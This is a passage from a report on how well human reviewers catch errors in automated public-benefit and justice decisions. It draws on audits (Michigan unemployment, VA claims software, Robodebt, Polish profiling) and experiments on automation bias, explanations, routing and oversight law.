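### Staff who apply the same faulty rule

By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had re-examined 14,454 cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An interim report gives reasons for the reversals. The last column of the table is an inference about what the original reviewer would have needed to avoid the mistake.

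| Reason for reversal | Share | What the reviewer would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | Weekly wage records, and freedom to depart from the rule |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% | Contact with the claimant |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | More time before deciding |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | A correct calculation of benefits |
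| The appeals body returned the case | 0.5% | Unknown |

Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. Suppose a cook earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Spread over all 13 weeks, the wages come to $600 a week, so the cook seems to have worked while claiming to be unemployed. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake, which is the rule of spreading wages evenly over the quarter. An investigator told to use that rule will reach the same false result as the computer.

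A reviewer cannot see these errors, however carefully they read the file. Training investigators to follow the agency's procedures more exactly could even have made matters worse. The US Department of Labor eventually disallowed the practice, which corrected thousands of cases at once.

Some of those people may not have been innocent. The agency reversed an averaged case unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and many employers did not cooperate. Some reversals therefore show only that the agency could not prove fraud. The agency also described the cases as having "some level of staff involvement", which could range from a full investigation to a brief look. About one reversal in 20 involved no overpayment at all, and only those cases clearly contained a mistake that an ordinary check of the calculation should have caught.

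### Failures with no reviewer

The 40,195 findings that Michigan's computer made alone show what can happen without a reviewer, but not how well a reviewer would have done. The same is true of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which averaged people's annual income across fortnights and demanded repayment of the resulting "debts", mostly without an official checking them. Officials told to apply the same averaging rule might have approved the same debts, although Robodebt is often cited as an argument for human review.

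The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has an automatic system for granting benefits to the survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from military service. It can grant a claim from start to finish, and it passes to staff any claim it cannot grant. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimates that nearly all of 8,100 automatic grants in one year had a legal or procedural fault, such as a letter that did not list the evidence. The evidence supported most of the grants, but at least 2 percent led to improper payments. The system's accuracy cannot fairly be compared with that of staff, because staff receive the claims it could not grant.

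### What it cost officials to disagree

The Polish job advisors described earlier rarely used their power to change the category that software had chosen for a job seeker. According to GISWatch, a yearly report on technology and human rights, the system scored each piece of information about a person from 0 to 8 and used the total to assign one of three categories, called profiles. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that 2 percent of people received the first profile, 65 percent the second and 33 percent the third. People in the third were less likely to get help.

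Kuziemski and Misuraca's 2020 study *AI governance in the public sector* reports that clerks questioned fewer than one in 100 of the algorithm's decisions. The EDPS described the clerks' workload and managers who discouraged overrides, and HIIG notes that the rules also made it difficult to change a person's category.

Advisors could also influence the result less visibly, through the answers they recorded. They asked job seekers open questions and then chose the closest standard answer from a list, which had 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised them to keep the list hidden so that job seekers could not manipulate their profile. An advisor who thought someone needed more help could have chosen a different answer before the software calculated anything, and nobody would have counted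 this as an override. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas concludes that the degree of automation depended above all on how staff used the tool.

The wrong profiles were hard to count, so researchers examined how the ministry had built the tool. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that it used unreliable data, misapplied a psychometric model and relied on a formula fitted to prior assumptions rather than to the results of analysis. The advisors had therefore accepted nearly all the profiles produced by a flawed tool. Their acceptance did not mean that their offices were satisfied with it. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed.

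Spanish police officers accepted VioGén's domestic-violence risk rating in 95 percent of cases. They could raise a rating but not lower it, so an officer who thought a rating was too high could not record an override. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a judicial review of 98 killings of women found that VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. These are grave failures, but a review that starts with killings cannot provide an error rate, because even a well-designed system will rate some victims as low risk if the low-risk group is very large. To assess the officers, a reviewer would also have to know whether they had evidence at the time that should have made them raise the rating.

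In the UK, the Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which cases officials should act on. According to training materials obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, officials who rejected a recommendation had to select reasons and write an explanation, while those who accepted it did not have to explain. This gives busy officials a reason to accept doubtful recommendations. The materials do not show how often officials did so or how accurate the recommendations were.

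Some Dutch caseworkers may also find it hard to overrule software. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a city that uses Avola software to apply the legal rules for welfare benefits. According to the city's public register of algorithms, the caseworker has the final say. One participant, from a civil society group, suggested that caseworkers might lack the time to disagree and might have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to check. The study had eight participants, none of them caseworkers, so this concern is plausible but unconfirmed.

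The city also knew little about how often Avola was wrong. Its impact assessment stated that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached". De Troya and colleagues point out that officials may handle complaints one at a time without looking for a pattern. A fault in the rules could then persist even if caseworkers corrected every wrong result they noticed.

Having to give a reason does not always stop people from overriding. VA staff must justify every override in their rating software, though they can often choose the reason from a list or type a few words. They still made about 50,800 overrides in six months of 2024. Experiments that vary how much effort it takes to disagree are a better guide to the effect of that effort than comparisons between agencies, which differ in many other ways.

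### An audit of overrides in veterans' claims

The VA's rating software helps staff decide how disabled a veteran is and when payments should start, using calculators and warnings that staff can override. It applies fixed rules and is not a modern AI system, but the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) is unusually useful because auditors checked whether a sample of 244 overrides followed the law and the evidence.

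| What staff overrode | Estimated overrides | Sample | Override not warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that two ratings cover the same symptoms | 25,900 | 61 | 18% |
| Warning against a needless medical re-examination | 660 | 137 | 73% |
| Warning about extra benefits for housebound veterans | 11,400 | 10 | None found |
| Disability rating calculator | 12,600 | 24 | None found |
| Start date calculator | 160 | 12 | None found |

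About 5,200 of the 50,800 overrides were not warranted, so correct overrides outnumbered wrong ones by almost nine to one. By the test described earlier, staff did considerably better than if they had followed every warning and calculator. This is some of the strongest evidence from a working agency that reviewers can improve on software, although this software applies simple rules with known gaps, and a warning that two ratings might overlap is partly meant to make staff check.

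Re-examination warnings are the exception. Staff who overrode them were wrong nearly three times as often as they were right, so following the software would have been better. In one case, a veteran was due a 100 percent rating for six months and then a 10 percent rating. The claims processor overrode the warning, ordered another examination and left the higher rating in place. The mistake cost about $16,000 in benefits and $490 for the examination. Staff were good at correcting one part of the system but made another part worse, which an average across all overrides would have hidden.

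The favourable results are less certain than they appear from the zeros in the table. In 2025, the VA's compensation staff reviewed overrides with a focus on the rating calculator and judged only about 64 percent accurate. If that were the true rate, the chance of drawing 24 good overrides in a row would be about one in 45,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably used different standards or looked at different kinds of override. Even at 64 percent, correct overrides would outnumber wrong ones by about four to one across the whole system.

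The auditors did not examine the outputs that staff had accepted, so the audit cannot provide a correction rate. Some of those outputs were certainly wrong. In a separate review, the VA Office of Inspector General confirmed that a calculator for additional monthly compensation gave wrong results for several combinations of disabilities. Its figures could go straight into the claim, and a reviewer would notice a mistake only by recalculating them.

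Staff got no regular feedback on whether their overrides were correct. The VA gave quality teams the job of checking overrides in January 2018 but dropped the procedure a year later, partly because it had found most overrides to be correct. By the time of the audit, one office had more than 15,000 overrides awaiting review, some offices had backlogs dating to 2017, and some employees did not know that the review tools existed. Staff in some offices told the auditors that they assumed their overrides were accurate because they had heard no criticism. The VA has agreed to bring back individual feedback and to define what counts as a valid justification.

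### Poor guidance and unreliable tools

Other VA audits show, as the Michigan case did, that staff cannot reliably correct software if their instructions are wrong. In a project that began in December 2021, software compiled blood pressure readings and medications into a summary for staff deciding hypertension claims. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) found that the summaries omitted some readings and got others wrong, and that staff had wrongly decided 16 of 60 claims.

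The auditors mainly blamed the project's written guidance rather than automation bias. The guidance differed from the agency's manual on how to assess blood pressure and when the evidence was sufficient. The summaries carried a warning that staff must check the full file themselves. A reviewer who did so could find a missing reading and still decide the claim incorrectly by following the guidance.

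Local quality reviewers reported 100 percent accuracy for summaries in which the auditors had found faults, and a contractor later found deficiencies in every summary it examined. One of the project's leaders acknowledged that the local reviewers, who knew veterans' claims, were not experts in automation. The VA has since improved the summaries, and the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation on them in December 2025.

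After the PACT Act of 2022 extended benefits to more veterans exposed to toxic substances, staff had to choose among several possible start dates for payments. The VA Office of Inspector General's *The PACT Act Has Complicated Determining When Veterans' Benefits Payments Should Take Effect* (2025) estimated that 24 percent of 131,000 claims in the law's first year had the wrong date. Neither of the two tools for calculating dates could handle the new law properly, and the initial training lacked detail and examples.

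Staff had bad tools and inadequate training at the same time, so the audit cannot show the separate effect of each. Staff overrode the start date calculator in the rating software only about 160 times in the six months that auditors examined in 2024, and all 12 overrides in the sample were justified. The low number does not separate the effects either, because it could mean that staff accepted many wrong dates, or that they knew the calculator was unreliable and worked out the dates without it.

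### The July 2026 hearing

The VA now plans to use more capable AI. In *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony to a House subcommittee on July 13, 2026, Thomas (2026) said that the department expected generative AI to help sort documents and make preliminary decisions on claims. Thomas is chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. If AI made preliminary decisions, claims processors would review finished recommendations, which is a different job from using a calculator while deciding a claim themselves.

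Thomas warned that errors in such systems can be hard to detect, because even their designers may not fully understand how they produce an answer. The GAO had reported in 2021 that the VA did not adequately monitor whether claims processors completed required training, or assess what the training achieved. By July 2026 the VA had implemented eight of the GAO's ten recommendations on training, but had not yet shown that it was acting on its plans to evaluate the training.

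At a hearing, VA officials said that AI would not replace human claims processors, while Democrats worried about staffing levels (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Keeping a person in the process does not determine how many claims that person must review in a day. In *PACT Act Implementation*, Orto, speaking for the Veterans of Foreign Wars, asked that a qualified employee review all AI-assisted work before a decision goes out. The organization also asked for independent testing and continuous quality checks, because a software error can affect thousands of claims before anyone corrects it.

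Representative Nikki Budzinski said that some VA employees had reported incorrect information from the claims software. In November, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported similar complaints from employees, who said that mistakes by an automated tool could delay or deny benefits. A rise in errors as automation spreads does not prove that the software caused it, because the PACT Act also brought more claims and harder rules. The complaints show that some staff are catching mistakes, but not what share of mistakes they catch, because staff cannot report errors they miss.

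## Studies that vary how the review is designed and resourced

An agency that cannot quickly make its reviewers more skilled can still change how many cases they handle, what they see first and what happens when they disagree with the software. Researchers have tested some of these changes on people, but the evidence for others is mainly theory or arithmetic.

### Caseload and time per case

Giving reviewers more time should raise the correction rate, because they can open the documents instead of relying on a summary, but it requires more staff hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as an inequality in which the number of cases multiplied by the time needed for each cannot exceed the reviewers' available time.

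Attorneys at a Los Angeles court review requests for default judgments much faster than trained auditors did in a recent study. A creditor can request a default judgment, which is a win without a trial, when someone sued over a debt does not respond. Court staff then check whether the papers meet over a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, while law students whom the researchers trained to audit such cases took 14.1 minutes. The staff receive up to 30,000 requests a year, which would take about 7,000 hours to review at the auditors' pace instead of 2,000. At $40 an hour, the extra time would cost about $200,000 a year, and attorneys would cost more.

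The quick reviews missed serious faults. The audit covered 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, and 4 percent had a defect that should have prevented it, such as a debt too old to sue over. Staff had rejected none of the 92 requests in a random sample, although six had such a defect. Students who later reviewed cases without AI rejected 8 of 11 cases with these defects. They had up to ten minutes per case, but they also had an explicit checklist and knew they were in a study, so the difference cannot be attributed to time alone.

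*Flow-by-Flow* cites better evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application. After promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Promotion presumably did not make the examiners less skilled, so the lost time is the more likely cause.

*Queue & AI* (2026) models mathematically why this happens. As the queue grows, each minute of a reviewer's time becomes more valuable, so the reviewer checks only the most doubtful drafts. If the software also starts producing riskier drafts, reviewers check less when checking matters most.

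In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks.

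### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing the software's can compare the two, which should make errors easier to notice. But they must then decide every case from scratch, so the agency loses most of the time it hoped to save. They may also defend a first answer that was wrong, which would raise the false override rate.

In the aircraft experiments, having participants answer before they saw any advice did not stop some from following wrong advice or many from rejecting right advice.

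An agency could also hide the recommendation completely in some cases. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested this with about 200 people recruited online, who judged cases that software had passed to them because its predictions were uncertain. Those predictions were no better than chance. People who saw the prediction were right 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for those who did not. Telling people that the software had passed the case on raised their accuracy from 57.4 to 60.4 percent. Accuracy was highest, at 61.9 percent, when people were told this but not shown the prediction.

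Hiding the software's answer helped because the answer was useless. If the software were right 95 percent of the time, hiding its answer would probably cause far more errors than it prevented.

### Explanations that persuade

Explanations can simply make reviewers agree more with software, though they are supposed to help reviewers see its errors. Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School, Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington and colleagues found this in a study of 228 evaluators, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025). The evaluators screened 48 real entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social projects. They had a 2.5-minute timer for each entry and passed or failed it on five criteria. Some worked alone, some saw a pass or fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some also saw its written reasons.

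The table shows how often evaluators made the decision that the AI recommended. The failure figures come from the paper's regression estimates.

| AI recommendation | AI not shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on factual criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Written reasons raised evaluators' agreement with a recommendation by about 12 percentage points when it was a matter of opinion, and they affected experts about as much as other evaluators. They made little difference when evaluators could check the recommendation against facts in the entry. In a benefits office, the risk that written reasons sway reviewers would be greater for "the applicant's account is not credible" than for "income above limit".

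More agreement did not produce better choices in any version of the study, but the versions differ on whether evaluators who saw reasons did better than those with no AI. In the first version, outside judges' ratings favoured the group that saw only recommendations over the other two. The conference abstract, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both AI groups outperformed unaided evaluators. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. According to Wright, the reasons led evaluators to reject more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The study measured quality by other people's opinions of the ideas, which is a much less certain standard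 than a correct income calculation.

A later experiment had a similar result for decisions with objective answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that written explanations made people rely somewhat more on AI predictions but did not substantially change the accuracy of people's decisions, however persuasive the text was.

Reviewers may also avoid explanations if opening them is optional. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which people acted as loan officers. When their financial incentives conflicted with fairness, they used the AI's predictions but avoided explanations that might have revealed bias.

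Confidence scores look more promising, because they can show a reviewer where to spend time. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that scores helped people rely less on an AI when it was wrong, while visual explanations produced only a small change that could have been due to chance. A score helps only if it is lower when the software is wrong. People can overreact to small differences between scores, so *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes grouping them into a few bands with carefully chosen limits.

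### Citations that a reviewer can check

For each legal requirement, Worledge and colleagues' court software recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted the passage or table that supported the answer. Users could open the quoted source in the original file. The files averaged about 55 pages.

The researchers tested it on 66 law students, who first had 80 minutes of training. Half of them, chosen at random, used the software. The figures below are averages over seven requirements.

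| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 88.4% |
| Software alone | 92.7% |
| Students with software | 93.7% |

Students with the software were 26 percent faster than those without it and, unlike the food-stamp caseworkers, slightly more accurate than the software alone. The one-point lead was not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that these novice reviewers did not reduce the software's accuracy. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the software's mistakes. Given the one-point lead, they must have replaced only about 3 to 7 percent of its right answers with wrong ones, compared with about 21 percent in the food-stamp trial.

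Accuracy is a poor measure here, however, because few requirements were defective. Someone who marked everything "satisfied" would have scored 93.8 percent and caught nothing. The paper's other figures imply that students alone caught about 67 of 89 defects and wrongly rejected 144 valid items, while students with the software caught about 75 and wrongly rejected 76. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from fewer false rejections.

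The trial had no group that saw recommendations without quotations, so it cannot show how much the quotations helped. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues that comes closer to measuring this. It found that AI highlighting cut the time 206 law students needed for legal complaints by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Quotations can also mislead, as happened with the physicians who trusted wrong answers that came with apparently supportive sources. A quoted line would help Ruth's reviewer only if it included the dates of the pay period.

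### Planted errors

In airport baggage screening, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and records whether the screener spots them. A benefits agency could likewise add recommendations it knows are wrong to a reviewer's normal queue and directly measure how often the reviewer corrects them. Seeing errors more often might also keep reviewers more alert, though it might lead them to override more correct recommendations.

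In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked AI-written financial briefs containing planted errors and could look up a limited number of lines in the companies' accounts. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three, and all of them with nine. Each result comes from 25 faulty briefs. An AI does not get bored or worry about its supervisor, so people's results could be very different. An agency could run the same test on its staff, varying minutes instead of lookups, to find out how much time they need to reach an acceptable correction rate.

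Measuring individual reviewers this way is slow. If one case in 100 is planted and a reviewer handles 50 cases a day, the reviewer needs ten weeks to see 25 planted errors. If the reviewer catches ten of them, the true correction rate could still be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. Results for a whole office would be reliable much sooner. The agency must also remove each planted case before it affects anyone, and the planted errors must include the kinds its software makes. To measure false overrides, the agency needs cases in which it knows the recommendation is right.

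### Feedback and accountability

Feedback on past overrides could improve both rates if reviewers learn which kinds of evidence misled them. But an agency that learns only from the errors its reviewers catch will underestimate how many the software makes. Suppose the software makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases and reviewers correct 40 percent, so managers see 200. If a heavier workload cuts the correction rate to 20 percent, managers will see only 100 and may think the software has improved, even though uncorrected errors have risen from 300 to 400. The agency therefore needs to check a random sample of accepted recommendations as well as overrides.

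The US Social Security Administration used records of its own decisions in a similar way. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* that staff at its appeals office charted the reasons courts sent disability cases back, then used such data to give feedback and plan training. They found that nearly all errors were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that usually worked. The effect of the feedback is hard to isolate because the office also changed its guidance, training and software.

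Making reviewers accountable for results is meant to increase their effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a theory by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which this becomes more expensive as software improves. One reason is that reviewers have fewer errors to catch. If a careful check takes effort worth $1 to a reviewer, and the agency pays a bonus only for errors caught, the bonus must be at least $10 per error when one recommendation in ten is wrong and $100 when one in a hundred is wrong. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, makes the related prediction that people put in less effort as AI gets better, so a stronger system could produce worse combined results than a weaker one.

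Bonuses did not lead the professionals in Merali's study or the recruiters and bankers in the European experiment to make full use of the AI, and public scrutiny before elections did not make bail judges noticeably more accurate. An agency that penalizes reviewers only for bad overrides would encourage them to approve everything, so it would also have to penalize them for accepting the AI's errors.

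### Second reviewers and limits on overriding

A second reviewer can either look for errors the first one missed or check the first one's overrides, and the choice matters a great deal. The table uses the earlier example of software that is right 95 percent of the time and reviewers who correct 40 percent of its errors and wrongly override 5 percent of its correct recommendations. It assumes 10,000 cases and two reviewers whose mistakes are independent.

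| Rule | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 200 | 475 | 0 |
| Override if either reviewer objects | 320 | 926 | 9,325 |
| Override only if both object | 80 | 24 | 675 |

The last rule makes review slightly useful instead of harmful, and it is by far the cheaper way to use a second person. It still lets 420 errors through, so it would suit an agency whose main problem is false overrides.

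Real reviewers make some of the same mistakes as each other, which would make the last rule less effective than the table suggests. Requiring a colleague's approval could also discourage people from objecting at all, as Allegheny's rule for flagged cases may have done. The Colorado social workers' group discussions do not settle the question, because every team in that trial used them.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) calculates how much human work a similar idea would require for academic papers. Adding a human supervisor to each of four human reviews adds four supervisory checks to the four reviews. If AI supervises two human reviews and two people supervise one AI review, people do only two full reviews and two checks. The comparison measures work saved, which does not depend on anyone being more accurate.

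An agency could also let only reviewers with a good record override the software. This might work, since judges' results against the algorithm in the bail study were fairly stable over time, but the study did not test such a rule. The main difficulty is telling skill from luck. A reviewer whose overrides are right only half the time, and so add nothing, has a 13 percent chance of getting at least 13 out of 20 right. In an office of 60 such reviewers, about eight would reach that mark by luck. With 100 audited overrides, the chance of getting at least 65 right falls to about one in 570, but a reviewer who rarely overrides might take years to make that many.

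Reviewers without override rights would still need a way to report that Ruth's pay stub covers two weeks. They could refer the case to a colleague who has those rights. This resembles the rule that both must object and would require the same kind of extra review.

### Sending only doubtful cases to people

Selective routing lets the software decide cases where its confidence is high and sends the rest to a person. This should improve results because reviewers get the cases where the software is more often wrong and have more time for each one. However, no reviewer sees the mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

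The way an agency measures a model's confidence can greatly change how many cases go to a human reviewer. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had a language model sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the same set-up, and treated human coders' labels as correct. A label from the model went to hypothetical human review if its confidence score was below 0.99. The eight versions were almost equally accurate, but the share of labels sent to review ranged from 0.9 to 41 percent.

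| Version | Accuracy | Sent to review | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 36.0% | 83.6% |
| Model reasons step by step first | 68.5% | 0.9% | 68.7% |

These figures imply that a reviewer would see about 240 of the standard version's 365 errors, but only about six of the other version's 378. This may be because Yorke's program read the score at one point in the model's output, which could come before the final answer when the model wrote out its reasoning first. The score might then have had little to do with the answer. An agency that changed its prompt without checking the score could lose nearly all of its human review and notice no change in the software's accuracy.

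Yorke's November 2026 study did not test any reviewers, so it shows which errors a person would have had the chance to correct, but not how many they would have corrected. Sending reviewers only the questions on which the eight versions disagreed would have missed 191 questions that all eight labelled the same way but differently from the human coders.

Small differences in software can also greatly change how much work is routed to human reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work, while the second needed them to review 29.6 percent. For an agency with 10,000 cases, that is a difference of 960 reviews.

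Routing can change the kind of mistakes people make as well as the number. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared 259 clinicians working alone, with every AI prediction, or with some predictions withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led clinicians to miss more conditions. The test also favored routing, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, which no working system could do.

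Improving the AI's error detection and improving the human reviewers may help food-stamp review about equally. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, the combined review brought 26 of 27 jurisdictions below the 6 percent target when the AI flagged 80 percent of the errors it could in principle detect. Flagging all of those errors would bring all 27 below the target, and so would having reviewers correct every real error the AI flagged. Finding more errors also gave the simulated reviewers more false flags to dismiss.

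### Software that checks a person's draft

In the Social Security Administration's disability program, which has about 1,500 judges, software checks people's work, the reverse of the usual order. The software, called Insight, checks draft decisions for roughly 30 possible quality problems. A staff member clicks a button and sees, for example, that the draft cites a rule for a different age group from the claimant's. Insight does not recommend whether to grant the claim or how to fix the draft, and its screen includes a reminder that an alert is only a starting point.

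This arrangement avoids some of the risks of reviewing a recommendation. The person has already read the file and reached a decision, so the software cannot influence that first judgment. If the software misses a problem, the person is no worse off than without it, unless expecting an alert has made them careless. False alerts still take time and could lead someone to change a correct draft. The agency also saves less labour than it would if software wrote the decision.

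The evidence on Insight's effect is encouraging but weak. Glaze and colleagues, some of whom worked on the agency's AI tools, report that internal studies associated its use with better drafts, better recognition of problems on appeal and more efficient work. In an early release in 2017, appeals staff could choose whether to use it, and most of those surveyed found its alerts accurate. Staff who chose to use it may already have been more careful than their colleagues. Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that there has been limited formal evaluation of its effect on accuracy and on how often cases come back for another decision. The agency spent millions of dollars over several years on the software, which depended on detailed records and highly structured decisions that many agencies lack.

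### How an agency could measure its own reviewers

To know what its reviewers contribute, an agency needs to measure how well the software performs alone, how well the person performs alone, and how well the person performs with the software. The software's accuracy is not enough to predict how well the two perform together. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that the best choice among the three arrangements also depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the software's, and on how well the person accounts for that overlap.

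To get its figures, the agency in the opening example could draw its 1,000 audited claims at random from closed claims, including approvals and denials, and remove the original decisions. It would exclude any claim that developers used to build or adjust the software, as Worledge and colleagues did by using 20 cases for development and keeping 168 others for testing.

The agency then establishes the right answers before anyone sees the software's results. Three trained people judge each claim separately, with more time than ordinary reviewers get and, where possible, new evidence from the claimant or employer, and the majority decides. Worledge and colleagues used the same majority rule after finding that pairs of auditors agreed between 88 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the requirement.

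Next, the software processes every claim, and two reviewers also decide each one, one with the software's recommendation and one without. Every reviewer gets some claims with recommendations and some without, in random order, never sees the same claim twice, and has the usual screen, workload and time limit. If the agency tests only its best staff or lightens their workload, it will learn little about its ordinary reviews.

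The agency then takes the decisions by reviewers who saw the recommendation and sorts them into four groups. The table shows these groups, with figures from the opening example and terms from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026).

| | Software right (900) | Software wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer follows it | 840 correct adherence | 70 detrimental adherence |
| Reviewer overrides it | 60 detrimental override | 30 corrective override |

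The correction rate is 30 percent, the false override rate is 6.7 percent, and reviewed decisions are right on 870 claims, 30 fewer than the software alone. Allowing for chance, the loss could be anywhere from about 11 to 49 claims, so the agency can be fairly sure that its reviewers are making the results worse. With 200 claims and the same rates, the range would include zero, and the agency couldn't tell whether review helped or hurt. The range would also be wider if only a few people reviewed all the claims, because one unusual reviewer could change the result.

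At five minutes a review, the 2,000 human decisions would take about 170 hours. Establishing the correct answers would take about 700 hours if each judgment needed 14 minutes, as in the Los Angeles audit. At $40 an hour, the whole test would cost around $35,000. The agency could then compare designs by randomly giving some reviewers more time, quotations or a rule that a colleague must confirm overrides, changing one thing at a time.

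### When the law does not allow a software-only group

Running the software alone on live claims would give the most direct comparison, but the law may require a person to decide, as Colorado's did for some child-abuse reports. Even where it does not, randomly assigning claims to the software alone would leave some people without a reviewer who might have caught a mistake. A wrongly denied family could go without food because of a test it had not agreed to join.

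An agency can instead hide the software's predictions from the people who decide cases. The Social Security appeals office used a model to estimate which claimants would win but did not show the estimates to adjudicators, to avoid prejudicing them. Staff could then compare the model's predictions with decisions it had not influenced. The model marked about 10 percent of cases as likely awards, when the usual rate was 2.5 to 3 percent. The office did use the predictions to move likely awards forward in the queue.

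Using past cases avoids most of the ethical problem because the test cannot change what happens to anyone. Worledge and colleagues consulted their university's ethics board, which told them their study did not need formal approval. Their court files were public, but benefits records are confidential, so an agency would have to keep them inside its own systems or remove identifying details. It would also need a plan for correcting any wrongful denials it discovered.

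A closed file is also an imperfect substitute for a live claim. It may lack evidence that nobody collected because the claim was denied early, and reviewers cannot telephone the applicant. A test on past files may therefore underestimate how many errors reviewers would correct on live claims. The agency could check this by having auditors re-examine a random sample of newly reviewed claims, including those where the reviewer accepted the recommendation, and comparing the auditors' findings with the software's recorded answers.

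## What laws and official guidance demand of reviewers

A law can require a person to approve every decision but let the agency choose the reviewer and decide how much time and power they get. The 41 policies in Green's 2022 survey follow three approaches, which Green ranks from least to most demanding.

| Approach | Policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
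| Stress the official's discretion | 14 | Wisconsin's ruling on risk scores in sentencing |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition |

Green found these documents by searching recent legislation, research and news, and the manuals for two disputed kinds of US risk tool. Ten of the 14 documents in the middle row concern those tools, so the counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide.

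Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as it stood in 2021, is also in the middle row. For federal decisions with a high or very high impact, it required specific points at which a person could intervene and required a person to make the final decision. Those provisions let a person correct an error but do not ensure that the person can recognize one.

In the Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS if they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that is never allowed to change a sentence is useless. If the court doubted the score's accuracy, he argues, it should have examined it instead of relying on judges to make up for any errors.

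### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing a "high-risk" system between its supplier and the agency that uses it. The high-risk category includes some software used in public administration. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also provide the system in a form that lets them "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since most of the students in the spacecraft experiment who had only heard a warning missed the computer's first failure.

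The agency's main duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, is to choose reviewers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 26 sets no minimum time per case. "Support" could include time, but the agency is free to organize its own resources. The agency must monitor how the system operates and keep any logs it controls for at least six months, but Article 26 does not require it to measure whether its reviewers correct errors.

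Article 26 lists competence and training separately. Nearly all the Sydney passport officers had taken a course in comparing faces, yet they were no better at it overall than students, so a course certificate would not be evidence of their competence.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check whether an organization complies, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that the screen has an override button and that the reviewer attended a course, but only an experiment could show whether the reviewer presses the button when the software is wrong.

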